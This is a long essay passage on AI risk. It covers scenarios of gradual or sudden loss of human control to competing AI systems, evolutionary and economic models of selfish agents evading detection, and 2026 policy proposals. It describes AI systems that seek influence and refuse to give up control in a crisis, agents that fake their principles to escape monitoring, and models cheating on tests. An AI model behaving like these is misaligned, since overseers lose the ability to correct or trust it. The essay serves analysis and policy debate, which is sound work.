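Both arguments assume that the AIs still gain something from the human economy. If the AIs collude but need people's work, they may tax people heavily but keep them alive. If they compete but have no use for people, people can't escape harm by fleeing to a rival, because the rival has no reason to take them in.

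## How humans could lose control to many competing AI systems

People could lose control to AI systems even if the systems never conspired and none became dominant. Scenarios of this kind combine the superintelligence account's idea that people can no longer understand or correct the systems with the competition account's idea that anyone who slows down loses ground to rivals.

Humans could lose control suddenly or slowly. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls an existential risk decisive if it comes from an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, and accumulative if smaller harms gradually weaken economic and political systems until they collapse permanently. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her main scenario, in which the harms include manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance and economic disruption.

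For example, suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 100, and a shock of 28 arrives every five years. If AI lowers that limit by 5 points a year, the society survives the shocks in years 5 and 10, but the one in year 15 destroys it because the limit has fallen to 25. Preventing the shock in year 15 would only delay the collapse until the next one, in year 20.

The distinction is how quickly humans lose control, not how many AI systems are involved. Many systems could fail together in a week, and a single system could gain control of a government over thirty years.

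### Christiano's whimper and bang

In 2019, Christiano described both speeds in an essay called *What failure looks like*. He thought that a catastrophe would probably not come from one powerful, malicious system that takes its creators by surprise. The first part of the essay describes a slow failure, which he called "going out with a whimper":

1. AI becomes very good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly, such as profit, votes or a low number of reported crimes. It improves much less at goals that are hard to measure, such as helping voters work out which candidate deserves their support.
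2. Institutions that use it do well by these measures, and for a while people really do get richer.
3. The measures then come apart from what people wanted, as the proxy theorem would predict. Companies make more of their profit by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints.
4. People correct the measures they can see are failing. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for them, so they give that job to AI systems too, and judge the results by yet another measure.
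5. Human reasoning gradually stops having much effect on where society is going.

In this account, the AI systems pursue only high scores. Competition makes it hard to stop using them, because a country that holds back falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. People have the best chance of intervening while they can still tell a good measure from a bad one.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Some outcomes, such as child deaths and hunger, are hard to fake for long. A government that kept tracking them could notice if they got much worse, even without understanding why. But no one could tell from these figures whether people still had any influence over the government.

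In the second part, which Christiano called "going out with a bang", some AI systems want influence for its own sake. Such a system would score well in training, because doing its job is a good way to get more responsibility. Training therefore can't easily distinguish it from a system that just wants to do the job. Christiano did not know how often such systems would appear.

AI systems that wanted influence would behave well as long as people could shut down a misbehaving system and recover. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might cause so many automated systems to fail at once that recovery became impossible. At that point, the systems that wanted influence would gain more by holding on to what they controlled than by cooperating. They wouldn't need to coordinate, because each would be responding to the same change.

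Competition contributes to loss of control by putting AI systems into vital jobs before anyone can check them properly. People could reduce the risk by keeping manual backups and not depending on a single design. If a country relies on 20 systems that each have a 5% chance of failing in a crisis, the chance that all of them fail is practically zero if they fail independently, but 5% if they are copies of one model that fail in the same circumstances. Buying the same model as everyone else may still be cheaper for each company.

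### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch published a scenario in 2021 in which companies automate themselves out of human control. It starts with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software soon does most of the managing itself, and companies that use it can negotiate and deliver faster than those that don't. Boards replace more of their staff, including the chief executive, and the departing workers get generous retirement packages.

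The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they can operate without the human economy. One mines materials, another builds factories and a third supplies electricity. Critch calls this a production web. People eventually realise that the companies' activities no longer serve human survival, but by then they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies keep expanding and use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

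Each company in the story has something like a drive to produce more, though none wants to harm anyone. Competition removes the companies that are slower to automate. Critch calls this kind of process "agent-agnostic", meaning it would continue even if different agents carried it out. For example, if one mining company refused to automate, another would take its contracts.

People could intervene most easily while the web of companies still needed human customers, workers or permits. If a law required every company to keep a human board with real power, no company would lose business to a rival by obeying it. But a company could move to a country without the law, and its customers might not care.

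The weakest point in Critch's story is when companies stop serving their shareholders, who would presumably put their own survival ahead of a company's growth. Christiano made a similar objection in a discussion with Critch. He argued that the scenario depends on AI systems that fail to serve their owners, since a system that did serve its owner would help the owner avoid such an outcome. If he is right, the production web still requires the usual kind of misalignment, and competition explains why the misaligned systems spread.

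### The economy, culture and the state

Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed the slow version in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose influence without any sudden jump in AI's abilities, and even if no AI system appeared to be misaligned. Their main reason is that institutions serve people partly because they need people's help. Once AI can do what people used to do for an institution, the institution has less reason to serve them.

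Companies need people as workers, managers and customers. As AI replaces workers, wages provide less of the money that people spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. This can happen even if the AI systems only pursue their companies' aims. Competition gives each company a reason to automate, even if its owners regret the overall result. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this process continuing until people can't afford basic necessities. It classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as involving many agents, so there may be no culprit to stop. Much of the remedy therefore has to come after automation, such as ensuring that people without jobs can still meet their needs.

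Songs, political ideas and other parts of culture have until now needed human minds to spread. AI systems could write most of what people read, and could also learn from one another's writing. They might aim only to attract attention, but competition for attention rewards content that exploits people's weaknesses. Ideas that harm the people who hold them could then spread more easily, including the idea that people should leave decisions to AI. People could respond by preferring human work or by choosing what their own assistants show them, though those who have grown attached to an AI companion may not want to.

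The state is the most worrying case, because people would also look to it for help with the other two. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would threaten most of its income, so it has to listen to its workers. If automation reduces that share to 5%, a strike would threaten little of its revenue, and AI could do the strikers' jobs anyway. The government could become very effective while largely ignoring its citizens. Military rivalry adds pressure to automate, since a state that waits for human approval may act too late.

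Citizens could still vote, and rich democracies already spend a lot on people who pay little tax. The argument is therefore stronger as an explanation of why governments might lose a reason to listen to citizens than as evidence that they would stop. Settling people's rights to income and political influence before automation would be much safer, because people have more bargaining power while the state still needs them.

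### Does selection favour selfish AI?

These scenarios leave open why harmful systems should become more common, since people could simply choose the ones that serve them best. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, answers with an argument from evolution. Natural selection doesn't require genes or biology. It operates on anything that meets three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

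- Individuals differ from one another (variation).
- Later versions resemble earlier ones (retention).
- Some variants spread faster than others (differential fitness).

AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects the most successful systems to be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, one company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law on the occasions when that is profitable.

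Suppose having fewer scruples lets some AI agents spread 2% faster than others in each generation. If these agents start as 1% of the population, they will make up half of it after about 232 generations. That would take 19 years if companies replaced their agents monthly, but less than eight months if they replaced them daily. Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations matters rather than the time, so very fast development could leave little time to respond.

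But the result depends on what people do to the agents they catch. If people find and delete 3% of the lawbreakers in each generation, the lawbreakers' growth factor is 1.02 × 0.97, or about 0.99, and they slowly disappear.

Hendrycks also uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, but the example fits his conclusion poorly. Browsers met all three conditions, and selection replaced Internet Explorer with faster and safer browsers because users preferred them. A trait can help an AI system spread and also be good for people, just as friendly dogs have done well because people like them. The three conditions therefore imply that selection will happen, but they don't determine which traits it will favour.

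In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich make this objection more precise by pointing out that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Wolves evolved without guidance, whereas breeders deliberately chose which dogs would have puppies. Boudry and Friederich think AI development resembles domestication, and that people might select for obedience even in a ruthless market. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they competed and reproduced without human supervision. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) makes the same point.

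Some biologists think AI is moving towards that kind of evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes a paper in a leading American science journal arguing that an era of "evolvable AI" is beginning. That era might be a major transition in evolution, of which there have been only seven or eight in nearly four billion years.

Dog breeders could see how their dogs behaved, and whether people can domesticate AI depends on how well they can see what they are selecting. Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes study this question in an economic model.

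### Machines that build machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) imagine an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine's software determines how many copies of itself the machine builds before it makes anything for people, and the machine installs the same software on every copy. People can't change the software, but they own the companies, choose which machines to buy and decide how much electricity each gets. They can also unplug any machine.

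In the efficient economy, each machine builds one copy to replace itself and uses the rest of its output for people. Then a copying error produces a few machines that build slightly more than one copy each. Whether these greedier machines spread depends on what buyers can see:

- If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can price greedy machines at zero. Companies then have no reason to give them enough electricity to multiply, and the efficient economy can be stable.
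- If buyers can't distinguish the machines at all, the greedy ones get the same electricity as the others and take over.
- If buyers see only an imperfect signal of how many copies a machine has built, the efficient economy is still unstable, however accurate the signal. In the only stable outcome, machines build nothing but machines and people get nothing.

The last result is surprising because an accurate signal should expose a greedy machine. The proof works because a very small deviation is so hard to detect. Let *h* be the number of copies a machine builds, and suppose that the signal can be wrong by up to *a* in either direction. An ordinary machine never gives a reading above 1 + *a*, so buyers can be sure that a machine is greedy only if its reading is higher than that. Even if they destroy all the copies whenever this happens, the greedy machines multiply in each generation by

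*h* × G(1 + *a* − *h*),

where G(*x*) is the probability that the error is no greater than *x*. The table uses an error of up to 0.1, with small errors more common than large ones (a triangular distribution).

| Copies built (*h*) | Chance that buyers detect it | Growth per generation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.005 | 0.1% | × 1.004 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | × 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 2% | × 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | × 0.92 |

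Buyers eliminate the machines that build 1.05 copies, but those that build 1.01 copies spread.

The theorem does not cover speed, which matters a great deal in practice. In this example, the fastest-growing machines need about 140 generations to double in number. If the signal were ten times as accurate, they would need about 14,000. Better monitoring could therefore give people a lot more time, even though it never makes the economy stable.

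The proof also requires large errors to become gradually rarer as they approach the limit. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5% chance of detecting a machine that built 1.01 copies, and it would die out if they destroyed its copies whenever they detected it.

The model's assumptions are fairly favorable to people, who can unplug machines that never lie or resist. The assumption that machines can install their own software unchanged is less favorable, because today's developers decide what goes into the next AI system and can retrain it. That difference will shrink if AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors.

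### Agents that police one another

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, starts from a worse position, in which AI agents already make nearly all decisions about production and people's only control is writing the agents' first principles. He asks whether the agents could keep one another aligned. In his model, some agents grow barley and others grow hops, and they must trade to make beer. Each agent decides how much of its beer to send to people and how much to invest in new farms, which will inherit its principles, so an agent that sends more to people has fewer successors.

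Chassang proves that plain generosity can't last, because selfish agents expand faster. A rule against trading with selfish agents doesn't solve the problem. While everyone is generous, nobody needs to use the rule, so an agent that loses it is at no disadvantage. Once enough agents have lost it, selfish ones can spread. Under a stricter rule, agents refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't hold the whole set of principles, including the rule itself. A population that follows this rule can resist a few selfish newcomers, because nobody else will trade with them.

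A population of generous agents can't resist a large number of selfish ones. Suppose the generous agents send half their beer to people, a fraction *u* of the population is selfish, and each type trades only with its own. A selfish agent can then invest *u* on average and a generous one 0.5 × (1 − *u*), so the selfish agents expand faster once *u* exceeds one third. To take over a selfish population, generous agents would have to make up more than two thirds of the total.

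If agents occasionally change type at random, this asymmetry determines which type prevails in the long run. In a population of ten, a single selfish agent has about a 2.6% chance of eventually taking over from the generous ones, while a single generous agent in a selfish population has about a 0.005% chance. The population would therefore be selfish about 99.8% of the time. Larger populations would be selfish even more of the time in the long run, but they could take extremely long to become selfish. In a population of 100, a single selfish agent has only about four chances in a billion billion of taking over. The result is alarming mainly if many agents change at about the same time, as they might after a faulty update.

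Chassang also ran the economy with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna making the decisions for 100 farms. Every agent began with a principle requiring it to send at least half its beer to people, and revised its principles after each of 100 rounds. Chassang repeated each version ten times.

| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Total beer produced | Trades completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
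| Share | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Share, and trade only with those who share | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| The same, with the stricter rule | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |

Policing helped, but the stricter rule gave people barely more beer than the simpler one because the agents refused so many trades. In the last twenty rounds, the share sent to people averaged about 6% across the three versions. The agents rarely became openly selfish. Many kept some language about sharing, but advice about growth and seeds displaced or weakened it, much as a company can keep its stated values long after they stop affecting its decisions.

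In the best design Chassang found, agents share with people and refuse to trade with outsiders only while agents like themselves are a large majority. When they are fewer, they behave selfishly to survive. With suitable thresholds, such a population is stable in his mathematical model even when mutations keep occurring. In the simulation, it supplied people with more beer for longer than the other designs did.

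This is a strange kind of alignment to hope for, because while these agents are in the minority, they may send people nothing, and an observer who saw only their behaviour couldn't distinguish them from selfish agents. The design also depends on agents being able to read one another's principles before trading, since an agent that could fake its principles would get the benefits of trade without sharing.

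Selection can also act on ideas rather than on whole agents. Chassang thinks this may have happened in the Hugging Face attack. Official reports don't indicate that agents copied themselves, but successful agents may have persuaded others through the message board, spreading their approach without creating new agents.

In both economic models, selection changes what AI systems aim for. Pinter's model holds the agents' goals fixed, so the price discipline it describes is less reassuring. An agent that values its company's profit may respond to prices, but agents that care only about expansion could outcompete it. The two models prove that selection can work against people even when nobody wants it to, and that ordinary buying and selling may not prevent it, but they don't show that this will happen.

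### When every system obeys its owner

The hardest case for both accounts is one in which no AI system goes wrong. Suppose two countries use AI to run their armed forces, and each must decide whether to keep human officers who can veto the AI's decisions. The officers make mistakes less likely but slow everything down. The numbers measure how well off each country would be.

| | Other country keeps its officers | Other country removes them |
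|---|---:|---:|
| Keep officers | 10 | 5 |
| Remove officers | 12 | 7 |

Each country asks its loyal AI adviser what to do. Whatever the other country does, removing the officers is better by 2, so both advisers honestly and correctly recommend it. Both countries end up at 7 instead of 10, with no human veto, an outcome nobody wanted.

Each AI system in this example pursues its owner's goals, and none pursues a harmful goal in the ordinary sense. We could describe the rivalry by treating the two countries and their advisers as one large optimiser, like the training loop in the sales experiment, that steers towards an outcome people dislike. But people have been caught in similar rivalries without AI. The example therefore supports the competition account's claim about danger, but not the claim that AI systems will have harmful goals.

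Losing control of AI systems could still lead to harmful goals later. Once nobody can veto the systems' decisions, a flaw in the next version will be harder to correct. Obedience today also does not protect against the selection that Hendrycks describes.

AI systems can obey their owners and still leave most people without control. If a thousand shareholders own every automated company and get exactly what they want, most people have lost control to those shareholders rather than to AI. That might be just as bad for most people, but the remedy would be to share out ownership or political power. Better alignment techniques could even make the owners' position more secure.

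Sienicki and Sienicki count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to get it back. Delegating work to AI is therefore not enough on its own. A city that lets AI run its water supply can take back control if it keeps engineers who can operate the pumps by hand. If it dismisses them and removes the manual controls, it may not be able to, even though residents would notice no difference in their water.

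### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios underestimate people's ability to respond. Owners can sell their shares, voters can elect a different government, and workers can strike. In his view, both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline, so society in their scenarios slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He compares the situation to a bank run, in which people's beliefs about a bank can bring it down whatever the state of its finances. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could change politics before that AI exists.

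Jedlička is right that a forecast shouldn't assume people will do nothing. But the criticism applies less well to Christiano, who expected popular movements for reform and even countries that slowed down. He worried that reformers would aim at the wrong targets and that cautious countries would lose ground. Resistance isn't always reassuring, either. Jedlička thinks it could bring major social conflict, and a government that feared its own citizens might automate its police sooner.

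Loyal AI could make resistance more effective. A voter who can't understand a thousand-page budget could ask her assistant whether it would weaken her influence, and a shareholder could ask the same about a company's plans. In the example of the two countries, a good adviser would recommend the best response to a fixed choice by the other country, but it would also propose a treaty. If the treaty imposed a penalty of 3 on either country for removing its officers, each would do better by keeping them, and both would end up at 10.

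The penalty has to be enforceable, which is easier for two companies under one government than for two armies. Each side would also need to check that the other's officers really could overrule the machines. AI might help with inspections, but both sides would have to trust it. The objection is therefore strong where courts and regulators already exist, but much weaker between rival states. It also assumes that people can tell a loyal adviser from one that tells them what they want to hear.

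Another objection is that people may lose influence, but this need not be a disaster. Most people today have less control over their food supply than a medieval farmer had, yet they eat much better. In a large and productive AI economy, even a small share might make everyone rich. If the economy grew to a hundred times its present size and people received only the 6% they got late in Chassang's simulation, they would have six times today's entire output.

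Whether that would be a catastrophe depends partly on one's values. Someone who cares most about the welfare of people now alive might gladly accept it. Someone who thinks people should govern themselves, or who hopes for a much better long-term future than the machines would choose, could see it as an enormous loss. But even the first person needs the income to last. The medieval farmer's descendants can vote, strike and take their money elsewhere if their food gets worse, but people in Chassang's economy have no way to demand their 6%. Any agent that sent them less would also expand faster.

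## What each account says should be done first

People would be wise to act while they can still demand a share of an AI economy, but the two accounts disagree about where to start. The market competition account blames incentives, so it implies that governments should first change what is profitable. The superintelligence account blames systems that nobody can correct, so it implies that governments should stop companies from building them until someone knows how to give them the right goals. Some measures would help with both problems, but others would reduce one danger and increase the other.

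### Changing what pays

Supporters of the competition account mostly want to extend laws that governments already apply to companies. Liability makes a company pay for the harm it does to others. Antitrust law stops companies from fixing prices or buying up their rivals, and regulators of medicines or aircraft set minimum standards for all competitors. Some also propose measures on wages and ownership, such as public shares in AI companies, so that people keep an income and some influence after automation.

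Liability is the most direct of these tools because it turns an externality into a cost for the company that causes it. But a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a product has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $1 billion of damage. A company that has to pay for the damage expects to lose $1 million, so it gains by spending up to that much to remove the risk. If the product instead had the same chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm would be $100 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion would expect to lose only $1 billion. It would turn down a $2 billion safeguard, even though the safeguard would prevent fifty times that much expected harm. Compulsory insurance would help with somewhat larger disasters, but no insurer could cover the largest, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

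Narayanan and Kapoor have worked out the most detailed programme of this kind. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate species. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan tells policymakers to worry about unchecked capitalism rather than superintelligence. His main recommendation is resilience, or making society better at absorbing shocks that nobody predicted. He would protect the free press and fair labour markets, train workers, open up public data and help useful AI spread through the economy. He opposes nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because he thinks it concentrates power and makes shocks more sudden.

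The programme depends on the claim in AI as Normal Technology that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives governments time and many places to intervene. This claim fits a diagnostic tool that a hospital can't use until a regulator approves it, but it fits the attack on Hugging Face poorly, because the main model involved had no customers and did the damage during an internal test. The test could be called a deployment, since the models had reached the internet, but a regulator who waited for a product launch would still have been too late to prevent the damage.

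AI Futures Project also objects that the most cautious users don't determine how quickly others adopt AI. Hospitals and courts may take decades to adopt a new system, but the group expects AI companies, government staff and armed forces to adopt it quickly. Sector rules are weakest for AI companies, because a medicines regulator, for example, has no authority over how they use their own models for research.

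### Buying time

In the superintelligence account, the first priority is alignment research, and the second is whatever limits on AI development would give that research time to succeed. Better incentives would not be enough, because a company could want to build a safe superintelligence and not know how.

Its supporters disagree about how much time that is. Eli Lifland, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Lifland (2026) points out in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the American lead over China is far shorter than that, so the United States probably can't slow down for long enough without an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate.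 If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing.

States might have selfish reasons to accept such a deal. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) list three dangers of racing. At most one country can win. The race could start a war, for example if a government acted hastily in a crisis because it feared that its rival's AI would soon be able to find and destroy its missile submarines. Even the winner could lose control of the system it had built. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint meant to beat China could push it into racing.

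A long pause would delay new medicines, and the countries that signed a treaty would have to let foreigners inspect their data centres, which could expose military and commercial secrets. An agency strong enough to enforce the treaty might also abuse its power. The case for a pause therefore depends on superintelligence being both dangerous and fairly near. Product liability and worker training are easier to justify, because both would do some good even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

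### Where the two programmes collide

If the leading five AI companies agreed to delay their next models by three months for extra testing, a safety researcher would consider it a responsible precaution. A competition authority would see rivals agreeing to withhold a better product from customers.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways to arrange such a delay:

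- Developers pause voluntarily when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities, under pressure from the public.
- They agree with one another to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests every participant's models, and all the participants pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

The paper describes coordinated pausing as promising but singles out antitrust law as an obstacle. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

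The two accounts conflict less than they seem to here. On the competition account, no company can easily slow down alone, so its supporters have a good reason to want a rule that binds every company. They distrust private deals between rivals, but a legal requirement largely avoids that problem because a legislature, not the companies, decides when to pause. A government could also exempt agreements from competition law if they covered only testing and the timing of training, were published, and expired after a fixed period. An exemption that also let the companies discuss prices would legalise a cartel.

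Open weights are harder to agree on. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Publishing them lets small companies and university researchers work without depending on a few suppliers. On the superintelligence account, the problem is that a developer can't recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them, and some of those people will remove the model's safeguards.

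Whether to publish a model's weights probably depends on how capable the model is. If it is only slightly more capable than models already available, publishing it adds little danger and gives customers a real alternative. If it could resist human control, keeping it secret would not make it safe either, because it might escape from the company that built it. For models in between, a developer could first give access to people who defend banks, hospitals and power grids, then publish the weights once they had repaired the weaknesses the model found.

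The accounts also pull in opposite directions on how many companies should build the most capable systems. More developers means less power for each, but also more chances for one of them to lose control. Suppose each of *n* developers has a probability *p* of losing control of a catastrophic system, and the probability that a dominant developer abuses its power is *c*/*n*. If the two outcomes are equally bad and the probabilities are fairly small, the total risk is about

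*n* × *p* + *c*/*n*,

which is lowest when *n* = √(*c*/*p*). The table sets *c* at 20%.

| Chance that any one developer loses control (*p*) | Best number of developers | Total risk with that number |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 20 | 2% |
| 0.8% | 5 | 8% |
| 5% | 2 | 20% |

Two people who want the same thing can therefore recommend opposite policies because they disagree about *p*. In the last row, the risk is 20% even with the best number of developers. Someone who accepts that row has a much stronger reason to want nobody to build the system yet, and should not be content with limiting the industry to two companies.

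The formula treats *p* as fixed, but rivals who hurry will make more mistakes. If each new competitor raises *p* for all the others, the best number of projects is lower than the table indicates. Governments could also limit the number of projects without limiting the number of people with a say in them. A single project that needed the consent of several governments and an elected assembly would create only one chance of losing control, and no one chief executive would be in charge.

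### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with three contributors to *AI 2027*, from a first draft by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. Both sides agree that alignment remains unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not let current systems run nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making on their own. They support independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and enough expertise in government to follow what companies are doing. They also want useful AI to spread through the economy, and they think rapid gains in capability would be dangerous if a company kept them secret.

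Their agreement is conditional, because all five expect AI to behave like a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI". They define this as systems that can learn, adapt, cooperate and work alone at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. They also accept that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal, but they disagree about whether it will come that soon. The three *AI 2027* authors' median forecasts were 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor think developing it would take a long period of feedback from the real world.

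They also still disagree about whether people could control a superhuman AI that had the wrong goals, so their common programme covers only the period before strong AGI.

That period may be shorter than either side expected. The five thought AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI systems were already making major mathematical discoveries in 2026. Audits and whistleblower protection still look just as sensible, since they are useful whether progress is fast or slow. Measures that take a decade, such as retraining much of the workforce, look less adequate.

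Narayanan has kept his framework but has become more specific about what could make it stop applying. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was the right way to think about AI's impacts "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In September he suggested a rule aimed at "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop in which AI systems build their successors without people, which he distinguished from AI that helps with research. He called the closed loop a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. Human involvement slows research, but Narayanan considers this good because it gives people points at which they can check what is happening.

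He still doubts that such a loop would lead to superintelligence. But a rule against it is a notable addition to a programme for governments that focused on deployment, because the rule would apply to development inside a company, before any customer used the result.

People can also support intervention while doubting that superintelligence is possible. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have no idea how to build one, and that it may not even be possible. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he wants governments to step in because he thinks the pursuit of superintelligence leads companies to run reckless experiments. He compares the Hugging Face incident to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest. He accepts that commercial pressure may have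 contributed, but mainly blames the companies' belief that humanity's fate depends on who wins the race. If he is right, removing the profit motive would not be enough to make the companies careful.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that combines both accounts. It warns that automated research could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but it does not ask anyone to use them yet. By September, 1,386 people had signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

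*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by the think-tank researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues, finds some empirical support for the letter's claim about rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. In response, it recommends measures meant to be worthwhile even if a government is unsure whether to slow AI down.

Amodei went further in September and called for companies to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. Like the letter, Amodei treats commercial competition as worsening the danger rather than causing it.

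Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns this into proposals for legislation. Companies would assess the risks of their models, submit the models to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The plan also includes the wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build later ones. The wait is meant to prevent the same closed loop that Narayanan would regulate.

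Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate how much this would delay AI progress. If the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, which he calls a generous assumption, it would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own 14-day trial version, if the company kept it up, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Putting off a large training run by six weeks, as Anthropic also did, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, but anyone who thinks alignment needs many years will find them discouraging.

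Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also hopes to use competition as a remedy. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that to lead the race to the top, Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence, and so it encourages its rivals to join both races.

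On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's proposal *People must remain in control of the future*, which takes a more favourable view of rivalry. It credits commercial competition with giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. But it also argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which assumes the danger that the superintelligence account describes. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

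Pachocki suggested setting such limits by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The push towards reinforcement learning is a serious problem, because that is the training in which models learned to cheat on tests. A limit on prediction alone could lead companies to improve whatever the limit left out.

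### Do the warnings serve the companies?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, and large companies could benefit from rules they had helped to write. For example, if the required audits cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $200 million would spend 25%. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, which would appeal to whichever company is ahead.

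Karpf (2026), a critic of the companies, agrees with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objects to letting the industry police itself.

Other parts of the plan are hard to explain as capture. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that a company should remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness even if it has complied with the new law, and that American states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company looking for protection would usually ask for the opposite on both points. Legislators could deal with the rest of the objection, and make Amodei's motives matter less, by exempting small developers from the most expensive requirements and choosing the evaluators themselves.

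Sacks's accusation is about one plan, but some critics distrust the warnings themselves. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, October 2026) argues against the theory that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound impressive or to keep out competitors. Alexander's main evidence is that people with nothing to sell have the same fears. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Alexander also points out that Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligence in a 2013 debate, before he worked in the technology industry. Several former employees, including Jacob Coxon, probably gave up millions of dollars when they resigned over the danger. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who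 runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere and did not begin as marketing, but weaker evidence that it is justified, since a whole field can be wrong about the future of its subject. It also doesn't rule out capture, because people can sincerely believe in a policy that benefits them financially.

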